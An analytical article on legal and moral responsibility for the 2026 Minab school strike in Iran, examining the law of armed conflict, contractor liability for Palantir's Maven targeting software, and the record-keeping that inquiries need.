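Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks that became a school ten years ago meets neither condition.

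Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Its proportionality rule also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A false target record distorts both sides of this comparison by adding a military advantage that does not exist and leaving out the civilians who are there.

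Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Anyone in a position to cancel or suspend the attack must do so if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

In case of doubt, Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not in military use. The United States long disputed that the presumption was part of customary law, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The presumption protects a building only if somebody doubts that it is in military use. An officer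 who reads "barracks" in a record has no obvious reason to doubt it, and a summary that omits the word "possible" removes a reason for doubt.

Lawyers disagree about which of these rules a mistaken strike breaks. *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the Minab strike probably did not violate distinction if planners honestly believed the school was part of the base. It sets proportionality aside because planners who think a building is military have no civilian harm to weigh. But it concludes that the strike almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch points out that nobody has produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. That lack of evidence would support calling the attack indiscriminate.

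The disagreement is partly about whether what an attack was directed at depends on what the attacker believed was there or on what was actually there. Even on the more lenient view of distinction, the attacker broke Article 57 if the verification was poor, but there may have been no violation at all if it was as good as circumstances allowed. A group of experts wrote that the strike probably broke the law, and a reply in Just Security objects that a mistake is unlawful only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. The reply accepts that relying on the old intelligence was "perhaps" unreasonable, but says the conclusion needs a fuller inquiry.

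### Feasible checks and self-imposed haste

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The law does not mention software, so it treats a detection or a generated summary like any other information planners rely on. Planners must verify the target, and checking that the summary matches a record is not enough if the record itself may be wrong.

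The checks required before an attack depend on the target. For a building that has stood for decades, opening a recent image and searching a public map are practicable. For a launcher that seems about to fire, an officer may have only the detection and a few seconds of video. The duty also covers preparation. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. By that standard, a force that uses Maven should know how often its detectors are wrong in the terrain where it is fighting, and whether warnings in the old database appear on the new screen.

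Better software can increase what the law requires. Without a tool to compare a strike list with public maps, a team might need several days to check 1,000 sites. Once a working tool exists, a commander who does not use it will struggle to argue that the check was impracticable. Palantir's new tools for rechecking intelligence could have this effect on future strikes, but they are not evidence of what was feasible in February 2026.

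Urgency can justify a shorter check. A force may lose surprise by waiting, and a slower attack can get its own soldiers killed. These count as military considerations under the law, so planners do not have to wait until they are certain.

But the attacker sometimes creates the haste. According to Hindustan Times, which relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, officials said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time available to finalise targets. If any self-imposed deadline were treated as making checks infeasible, a force could reduce its legal duties by planning to attack faster. The law is better read as counting a deadline only as far as military need justifies it for the particular target. Striking air defences in the first hour may be essential because aircraft have to fly past them, but a strike on a low-priority building could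 usually wait because the building cannot move.

On this reading, even if an officer does everything feasible in the one minute allowed for a target, the people who set that limit may not have done so. They may also be responsible, because Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it.

### The state

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* applies this to the Iran war and describes US forces' violations of the law of armed conflict as internationally wrongful acts of the United States. A claimant has to show that members of the forces carried out the attack and that it broke a rule, but does not have to identify the person at fault. If an agency kept a false record, a contractor's software repeated it and an officer approved the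 target, the attack is still attributable to the state.

The state then owes full reparation, which includes compensation and rehabilitation, according to Human Rights Watch. It must also investigate possible war crimes by its own forces and prosecute them where appropriate. Five UN-appointed experts raised this duty to investigate in a letter about Minab and other strikes, dated 20 July 2026 and published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

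The main obstacle to legal accountability is finding a court that will hear the case. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs both states' consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. In American courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Judges may also decline to review a decision to strike. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners denied that the factory had any connection with chemical weapons or terrorism, but the judges held that the dispute raised a political question outside their authority.

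A state may voluntarily pay the families without accepting that it broke the law. The payment helps them, but it does not settle whether the verification was adequate.

### The officer who approves the strike

To convict someone of a war crime for approving an unlawful attack, the prosecution must also prove a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly. A reckless officer is aware of a substantial risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway without good reason, whereas a negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed.

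Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* applies this distinction to Minab. If the attackers failed to identify the building as a school, Amnesty would call that gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. If they knew a school stood beside the base and attacked without taking feasible precautions, such as striking at night, Amnesty would consider the attack reckless and a matter for a war crimes investigation.

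A third possibility may be the most important for a system like Maven. An officer may not know that a particular building is a school, but may know that many records on the list are old and that some probably describe places that have changed. That officer is aware of a risk, and a court would have to decide whether the risk was substantial.

Who is answerable could depend on whether the court looks at one target or the whole list. Suppose each unverified record has a 1 in 200 chance of describing what is now a school or clinic, independently of the others. An officer who approves one of them has a 0.5 per cent chance of approving a school or clinic. For a commander who approves 1,000, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. Courts usually judge attacks one at a time, so this commander could argue that no single risk was substantial. That argument would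 be weak if the commander could have removed the unverified buildings from the list with little military disadvantage.

Courts also disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for unlawful attacks on civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. For wars between states, it also has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, apart from attacks that the accused knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer whom the tribunal would have convicted for recklessness might therefore have a defence at the ICC.

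An honest mistake is the officer's main defence. If the officer sincerely believed the school was a naval building, he or she did not intend to attack a civilian object. Courts judge such a belief on the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. It accepted that he honestly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him, although they were not.

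Consistent data on the screen could make this defence easier. The officer can point to a record, a detection and a summary that agreed, and may not have known that all three repeated one source. A prosecutor would reply that the officer could have checked the date with one click. The defence is much stronger if the screen hid the problem than if the officer saw a warning and dismissed it, so CNN's report that commanders overrode warnings on the Iranian records matters more to an officer's criminal liability than whether Maven suggested the target.

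Military law can also punish conduct that is not a war crime. Under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised its Minab inquiry to a "15-6" investigation, a formal army procedure that can lead to disciplinary sanctions.

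### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, an expert panel the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The panel classified the crime as an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property (paragraph 126 of its report).

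The mission concluded that US forces were responsible and that the school was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base next door. The mission also examined what the attackers could have known. The building had been a school since 2016. The report, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, lists murals for children, school signs and playgrounds that were publicly visible before the strike.

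The mission concluded from this that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence". It found that the United States had directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and had acted recklessly. In its view, this made the attack indiscriminate and therefore a war crime.

The argument for recklessness is weakest where it infers awareness of a risk from the visible murals. The murals show that planners could have learned the truth, which is evidence of negligence, but recklessness requires that someone recognised the risk. The reported warnings on the Iranian records would be more direct evidence of this if investigators could show that the people who approved the target had read them.

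The word "indiscriminate" also needs more explanation because US forces used a guided missile and hit the building they had chosen. Opinio Juris notes that lawyers normally use this charge for an attacker who is indifferent to what the attack will hit. An attacker who knew that a record might be wrong and did not care would come close to that. The mission's finding of an indiscriminate attack therefore depends heavily on its finding of recklessness.

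The mission's reasoning is simpler for a strike on the same day in the town of Lamerd. The mission says 22 civilians were killed or injured, although according to some accounts all 22 died. It identified the weapon as a US Precision Strike Missile and found it too imprecise for that area, whatever the intended target was. Because this finding depends on the weapon and its surroundings, investigators do not need to establish what anyone believed about a building. US Central Command denies striking Lamerd and has said the missile in the footage looks more like an Iranian one.

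Some lawyers who criticise the United States also find the mission's case incomplete. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) objects to the mission's legal analysis, although its author has no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

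"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The mission interviewed 73 people, inside and outside Iran, and used satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. It did not have the Pentagon's findings, and its evidence included no US response to its requests for information (paragraph 126). The mission cannot bring charges, although national or international prosecutors could use its work. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the ICC. A non-member state can accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but if Iran did so, it would also expose its own officials to investigation.

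The US government rejected the report without addressing its account of the targeting. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council over what it called persistent anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing.

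Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot provide the legal clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. At Minab, the reason is that anyone with a satellite photograph can see the murals, but the public cannot see the warnings on the screen or know what the people who read them were thinking. The Pentagon could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing its inquiry.

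### Superiors who set the pace and the staffing

Under the usual test, commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by people under their control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This requires a crime by a subordinate, so it would not apply to the superiors of the officers who handled the Minab target if those officers all made honest mistakes.

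The prosecution would then have to show that the superiors committed a crime themselves, through what they ordered or planned. Choosing to strike 1,000 targets on the first day is not unlawful in itself, nor is cutting staff. Those decisions become relevant if a superior knew that they left too little capacity to verify the target list and ordered strikes on the unverified targets anyway. Lawfare argues that the Minab investigation should examine whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of the structures meant to reduce civilian harm helped enable the attack.

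Causation is difficult to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that the staff cut months earlier would probably have reviewed the record for one particular school and recognised the mistake. A superior could also say that subordinates were free to ask for more time or remove doubtful targets. That answer would be less convincing if officers had asked and the superior had refused.

Superiors may still be best placed to foresee this kind of harm. The person who sets the pace can see the length of the target list, the number of reviewers and the backlog of old records, while each reviewer sees only the next target. Any evidence of recklessness could well be in a planning document that contains all three.

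### Analysts, operators and keepers of records

An imagery analyst who confirms a wrong label usually does not decide whether to attack. The analyst's responsibility depends on what was visible, what the task required and whether they recorded any doubt. Mistaking a crane lorry for a launcher in a grainy radar image may be reasonable. Confirming hundreds of labels without looking at the images would be neglect, although a prosecutor would still have trouble proving a war crime.

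Operators who launch a missile at coordinates from a headquarters generally cannot check them. The NATO bombing committee considered a similar problem in the case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US aircraft struck in 1999 after officials mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The committee thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information.

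That reasoning would protect most of the people involved in a strike like Minab. The agency that supplied the error may have had no part in the decision to attack. The keeper of a target record might have entered it years earlier, when it was true. Failing to update it can be negligent, but is unlikely to be a war crime unless the keeper knew that planners were about to use a false entry.

Disciplinary action fits this kind of failure better than criminal law, but only if someone had a specific duty to update the record. If the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for thousands of entries and nobody was required to check this one by a certain date, an inquiry may find a clear institutional failure but no individual who broke a rule. The analyst who noted the changes at Minab in 2019 had done at least part of the job. The note stayed in a separate tool, so responsibility may lie partly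 with whoever decided that the two systems did not need to be connected.

### Palantir and the developers of language models

A company that supplies a defective product to the US military can rely on a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because, his father claimed, the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

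- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

If Maven lacked a check for outdated records, and the Pentagon had approved detailed specifications without one, Palantir could meet the first two conditions. The third depends on what the company knew about how officers used the system. If Palantir had seen in testing that officers took the absence of a warning to mean that a record was sound, and had not told the Pentagon, its defence would be weaker. No public evidence shows that this happened.

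*Boyle* is harder to apply to software that changes every few weeks than to a hatch, whose drawings the government can approve once. If Palantir rewrites a prompt or replaces the language model after approval, a court would have to decide whether the specifications covered the new version. A specification that requires only "accurate summaries" may not be precise enough, because it leaves the company to decide how to produce them.

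Contractors have also had a broader defence for their role in combat. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), Iraqis who said contractors had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the claims, holding that state law does not apply to contractors integrated into combat activities over which the military retains command authority. Palantir's staff could argue the same if they worked inside a headquarters and followed officers' orders.

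The Supreme Court limited this kind of protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026). In 2016 a suicide bomber who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where Fluor was a contractor, badly injured the American soldier Winston Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber properly, and lower courts rejected his claims because they concerned combat activities. The Supreme Court revived the suit because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. A software company would therefore be more exposed to lawsuits if it broke its instructions, for example by deleting warnings its contract required, than if it built what the Pentagon had approved.

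The families of people killed in a US strike would still face an obstacle that Hencely did not. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of passengers sued the US government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed all the claims. It reasoned that, in such suits, the government owes no duty of reasonable care to people its forces attack in combat, even by mistake, and that the manufacturers should not have to pay either. *Hencely* concerned an enemy's attack on an American soldier, so it does not directly address that reasoning. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep Maven's logs out of court.

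The language model's developer is further removed. A claimant would have to prove that the model processed the record, that its output contained a mistake, and that the mistake affected the decision. Palantir or the Pentagon may have written the prompt and chosen the documents, which would let the developer blame them. A developer that told customers its model preserved uncertainty, knowing that the model regularly turned "possible" into a definite statement, would be in a worse position than one that disclosed its test results.

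The contract could give the Pentagon a claim against either company, even where the victims have none. Such a claim would help only if the contract set a measurable requirement, such as keeping the date of every record in a summary. Amnesty International wants investigators to examine how AI may have been used in the intelligence, the targeting decision and the precautions. Their findings would help show which company, if any, contributed to the error.

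### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and control it. A machine that changes its rules through learning may act in ways its makers and users could not have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them if they also had no control over what it did.

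Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have disclosed that the weapon could make mistakes, and cannot control the choices it makes after learning from experience. The commander orders its deployment but does not choose its individual targets. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

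The argument has four main premises, and they fare differently when a person approves every target.

| Premise | When a person approves each target |
|---|---|
| Nobody could predict the machine's error | True of the particular error, but often false of errors in general |
| Nobody controlled the decision | Formally false, though weak if the person had no time or evidence |
| The machine cannot bear responsibility | Still true |
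| Someone must be responsible for deaths in war | Unaffected, but disputed |

In the earlier example of a wide search, 31 per cent of the detector's marks were correct. An officer using it could not predict which marks were false, but could predict that most would be, which is enough reason to check each one. The first premise therefore fails as a general excuse for Maven's users, as long as someone has measured the error rate and told them.

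The second premise is stronger in practice than in theory. An officer who can reject a target has the final say, but cannot use it well without a way to recognise errors. If the screen shows only a false record and two statements copied from it, the officer has about as much control as Sparrow's commander.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that a human operator can take the blame for a complex system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car is designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

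Maven's arrangement seems likely to produce this result. Official policy requires a person to select targets, so each approval will usually have someone's name on it. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" could be blamed for an error, although he had little idea why the machine had flagged each target. It would be fairer to ask first whether he had the time, information and authority to catch the error. If he had all three and approved the target without looking, blaming him would not fit Elish's description.

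Several writers reject the conclusion that nobody can answer for such harms. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. This guarantees that someone will answer for the harm, but critics could call that person a willing scapegoat. The proposal is more persuasive for Maven, because a senior commander can demand tests, limit the pace and refuse to use a tool that hides dates. Others can fairly judge the commander on those decisions.

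In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted with criminal intent. This would separate compensation from blame, so families would not have to prove what an officer thought. It would also give the state a financial reason to reduce errors, although the payments would have to be large to affect a military budget.

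In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that nobody may be to blame for some deaths caused by a sufficiently reliable weapon. They compare weapons with bridges, which engineers build to withstand floods up to an agreed size. If an exceptional flood destroys a well-built bridge, it may be nobody's fault. This argument is reasonable if someone has set a tolerable error rate and tested the system against it. It does not excuse using an untested system, or failing to correct a record that several people had reason to correct.

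These replies leave a narrower gap in responsibility. With Maven, responsibility may be divided into parts too small for any court or disciplinary board to treat as serious. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands" in 1980. Software complicates it further, because one of the parts may belong to a program whose developer never knew about the target.

### One strike with four errors

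The drilling lorry in the earlier invented case can be used to apply these tests. Suppose the officer approved the strike, and a missile from the drone killed six employees of the water company. An inquiry establishes the following facts:

- The detector labelled the lorry a missile launcher, and an analyst confirmed the label after 15 seconds.
- The target record dated from 2017. Its keeper had received a notice in 2020 that the rocket unit had left, and had put it in a queue with 4,000 others.
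- The language model's summary left out the record's date. The software company knew from its tests that this happened in one summary in five, and had told the Pentagon.
- The officer read the summary for 40 seconds and opened neither the record nor the image. The lorry had been parked for three hours, and the drone could have filmed it for another 20 minutes.
- The officer's superior had ordered staff to decide on 60 detections an hour. The superior had read about both the queue and the missing dates.

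The strike probably would not have happened if the label had been correct, the record had been updated, the summary had included the date, or the officer had opened the record. No contributor can therefore escape responsibility just by pointing to someone else's error. Each one's legal guilt depends on what that contributor did and knew, rather than being a quarter share of the total.

| Who | Likely result | Main reason |
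|---|---|---|
| The state | Breach of the duty to verify, and reparation owed | The drone could have filmed the lorry, and nothing made the strike urgent |
| The officer | Possible discipline, but probably no war crime | Careless, but apparently unaware of the record's age |
| The superior | The strongest case for recklessness | Knew of both weaknesses and still set a pace that left one minute per decision |
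| The analyst | Probably no penalty | The two vehicles look alike on radar |
| The record's keeper | Possible discipline | Had the notice, but may not have had the staff to deal with it |
| The software company | Probably protected by *Boyle* | Disclosed the defect, if the Pentagon had approved the design |
| The model's developer | Probably no liability | Did not control the prompt or know of this use |

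The state's position is the simplest, because the claimant can combine all the errors even though the officer, the keeper and the superior each knew only some of the facts. The drone's camera was available, the lorry showed no sign of preparing to fire, and those who planned the attack did not use the 20 minutes.

The table may make the superior's guilt look more certain than it is. A prosecutor would have to prove that the superior recognised a substantial risk to civilians, not merely a risk of lower-quality reports. An email warning that "old sites may now be civilian" would be powerful evidence. A slide describing the missing dates as a formatting problem would help the defence.

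Small changes to the facts would alter several of these results. If the officer had opened the record, seen "2017", and approved the strike to meet the hourly quota, there would be a serious case that the officer was reckless. If the company had hidden its test results, it would no longer meet the third condition of *Boyle*, although the families' claims might still fail because of *Koohi*.

If rockets had come from the district five minutes earlier and the drilling lorry had begun to raise its mast, it could have looked much like a launcher from above, and people might have died if the officer had waited 20 minutes. The officer's mistake could then be reasonable, and the strike might be lawful even though the target was civilian. The keeper would still have left the notice in the queue, and the superior would still have set the quota. The six families would have lost just as much, but they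 would have no right to reparation under the law of war if the attack broke no rule.

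## What rules, records and past inquiries deliver

The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Minab strike in March 2026 but had not released its report by 4 December, nine months after the strike. US rules for autonomous weapons mostly do not cover software that recommends targets to a person. Earlier inquiries into mistaken American attacks published findings but rarely led to serious punishment.

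### What an investigator would need

In the invented lorry case, the inquiry knew that the officer had read the summary for 40 seconds without opening the target record. A real inquiry would know this only if the software had recorded it.

| Record to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Dates and sources of the images and of the target record | Whether newer evidence existed when the officer decided |
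| The detector's version, score and threshold | Whether the same detector is likely to repeat the mistake elsewhere |
| The language model's version, the prompt, the entries it received and its full reply | Whether the model dropped a warning or never received one |
| What was on the screen at the moment of approval | Whether the officer could see the record's age |
| Which files the officer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked at the evidence behind the summary |
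| Who confirmed, changed and approved the target | Whom to interview |

The investigator needs the model's reply exactly as the officer saw it. Rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it, because a language model can word its answer differently each time, and Maven has probably switched models since February. The investigator also needs old versions of the target record. If someone corrected the Minab entry after the strike, the current version would not show what the planners read.

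Storage costs do not justify failing to keep text. At about 3,000 characters a page, the 6 million pages that officials say Maven processes each day would take up 18 gigabytes, or 6.6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Saving a 2-megabyte picture of the screen at each of 1,000 approvals would add 2 gigabytes a day. Security is the harder problem, because one archive would hold records of a force's targets, sources and mistakes.

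Palantir's product documentation describes audit logs that show who did what in its software, when and where. In its 2023 demonstration of AIP for military users, the company also promised a secure digital record of what people and AI did. The software can evidently keep such records, but there is no public list of what Maven saves, how long it keeps the data or who may read it. CSIS drew on unpublished Palantir documents for its description of Maven but does not mention logs.

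The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI include traceability, meaning auditable methods, data sources and documentation. They do not specify that a targeting system must save prompts or screens, which leaves room for wide differences in what records are kept. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI, which users must generally keep for at least six months, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A European force that buys Maven would have to write such a requirement into the contract.

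Getting access to the records is a separate problem. An officer running a military inquiry can ask the command for its logs. The Pentagon's inspector general has broad powers to obtain records, but the defense secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry that touches operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. Congressional committees can demand documents but may have to fight for them. If a victim's lawyer sought the records, the government would probably claim they were state secrets.

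Even a complete log can show only that an officer opened an image for three seconds, not what the officer noticed. A partial log may also misdirect an inquiry. If Maven saved only the final approval, the inquiry would have the officer's name but no record of the summary that misled the officer, which would make the misplaced blame that Elish describes more likely.

### Directive 3000.09 and recommended targets

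Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The January 2023 text requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as realistic testing and adequate training for operators. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them.

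The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, given earlier. Maven falls outside that definition if an officer selects each target, and so does a Tomahawk flying to coordinates an officer approved.

A second category in the directive, the semi-autonomous weapon, fits Maven more closely. Such a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. Maven does roughly this before a strike. One could therefore argue that Maven, a drone and its missile together form a semi-autonomous weapon system, in which case the requirements for testing and training would apply.

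The directive governs weapon systems, while Maven is a general command system that passes targets to many weapons and also handles supply and routine reports. A lawyer could reasonably classify it as an intelligence tool that the directive does not cover. Even if the directive does cover Maven, its strictest safeguard, approval by senior officials, would still not apply, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need it.

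The more important gap is that a single click satisfies a rule about who selects the target, just as a careful review does. The directive sets no minimum review time, no limit on a record's age and no test of how many errors reviewers catch. It is also a policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon only to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

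### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its member states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but the Pentagon's own rules require a legal review of weapons before it acquires them.

A targeting interface could be a means or method of warfare because it changes how a force chooses what to attack, even though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36 on roughly this ground. States that read Article 36 narrowly would review the missile but not the software that suggested its target.

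A review of Maven might not have prevented the Minab strike. Reviewers normally ask whether a weapon would break the law when used as intended, and the Tomahawk passes that test because it can hit a chosen building precisely. Maven might pass too, since an officer can use it to find real military targets. The danger at Minab came from combining an accurate missile with an old record and a hurried review. That danger would appear only in a test with realistic records and staff under time pressure.

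Legal reviews are also hard to time. They usually take place before a weapon enters service or after a significant change. If the language model changes twice in a year and engineers rewrite its prompts in between, reviewers need a rule for which changes are significant. One workable rule would be to repeat the summary test suggested earlier after every change and reopen the legal review if the results get worse.

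### Fewer testers and civilian-harm staff

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cut to save about $300 million a year.

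A service that wants to field a system quickly has less reason to look for failures than an outside tester does, though some of the office's work may well have duplicated the armed services' own tests. Maven would be hard to test even with the larger staff, because testers would have to examine detectors, database links, prompts and human reviewers together. CSIS adds that the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon was not tracking progress towards specific goals for its wider command-and-control effort and had limited awareness of the lessons from its experiments. More testers would not fix these problems unless somebody had decided what the system should achieve.

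After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote the plan's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth later cut the centre's workforce by about 90 per cent, but gives no official reason. Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. Speaking about policy in general, Hegseth rejected "overbearing rules of engagement" in a September 2025 speech to senior officers, but he did not give this as the reason for the cuts.

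Central Command says it is still working to reduce civilian harm. The Straits Times reports that the command held a symposium on the subject in Tampa in October 2026, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Such meetings can improve procedures, but someone still has to apply them to each target list.

### How three earlier inquiries ended

The United States has investigated mistaken attacks before, and the results give some idea of what to expect from an inquiry into Minab.

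| Attack | Deaths | Discipline | Payments | Days until public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | None | 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims' families, in 1996 | 47 |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | 16 people, all without criminal charges | 6,000 dollars per death and 3,000 per injury | 209 |
| Family home in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None | Offered, amount undisclosed | 66 |
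| School in Minab, 2026 | At least 156 | None announced | None announced | More than 279 |

**Iran Air Flight 655.** Crew members of the USS *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, but data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry concluded that the equipment had worked and that people under stress had misread or misreported what it showed. Without the tapes, investigators might have had only the crew's sincere but mistaken memories. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for one officer.

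Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting legal liability.

In Kunduz, an American gunship fired for about half an hour at a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The crew believed they were attacking a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure then kept them from receiving information in flight. A headquarters received the target's coordinates about a minute before the gunship began firing but did not match them to the hospital.

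This case supports the argument for a combined interface, because a system that compared every proposed target with the no-strike list could have raised an alarm within that minute. Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages and gave 16 people administrative penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command. It concluded that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The charity asked for an independent inquiry, but none took place.

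A drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul for hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack, then killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after a *New York Times* investigation cast doubt on its account. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though the Air Force's inspector general said the child was easy to miss. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and found no violation of the law, and nobody was disciplined.

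In March 2026 Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a CSIS panel that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", Air Force Times reports. The three cases give this only limited support. Some officers at Kunduz lost their posts, but no court tried anyone for any of the attacks. That outcome may be fair to people who made honest mistakes. It also means an investigation can identify a preventable error while no one, including the people who set up the procedure, faces a serious penalty.

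Payments to victims' families varied even more than punishments. Without adjusting for inflation, the family of a wage earner on the Iranian airliner received 50 times as much as the family of someone killed at Kunduz. Iran's government had pressed the airline victims' claim in an international court. If Minab's 156 dead included 120 pupils and 36 wage earners, their families would receive about 29 million dollars at the airline rates, unadjusted for inflation, and less than 1 million at the Kunduz rate.

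### Congress and the Minab report

Forty-six Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in early March, and more than 120 House Democrats did so on 12 March, within two weeks of the strike. Air Force Times reports that the House members asked whether the Pentagon had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a human had verified it. With complete logs, investigators could probably answer the first question in a day. The logs would also help with the second, but they could not show how carefully anyone had checked.

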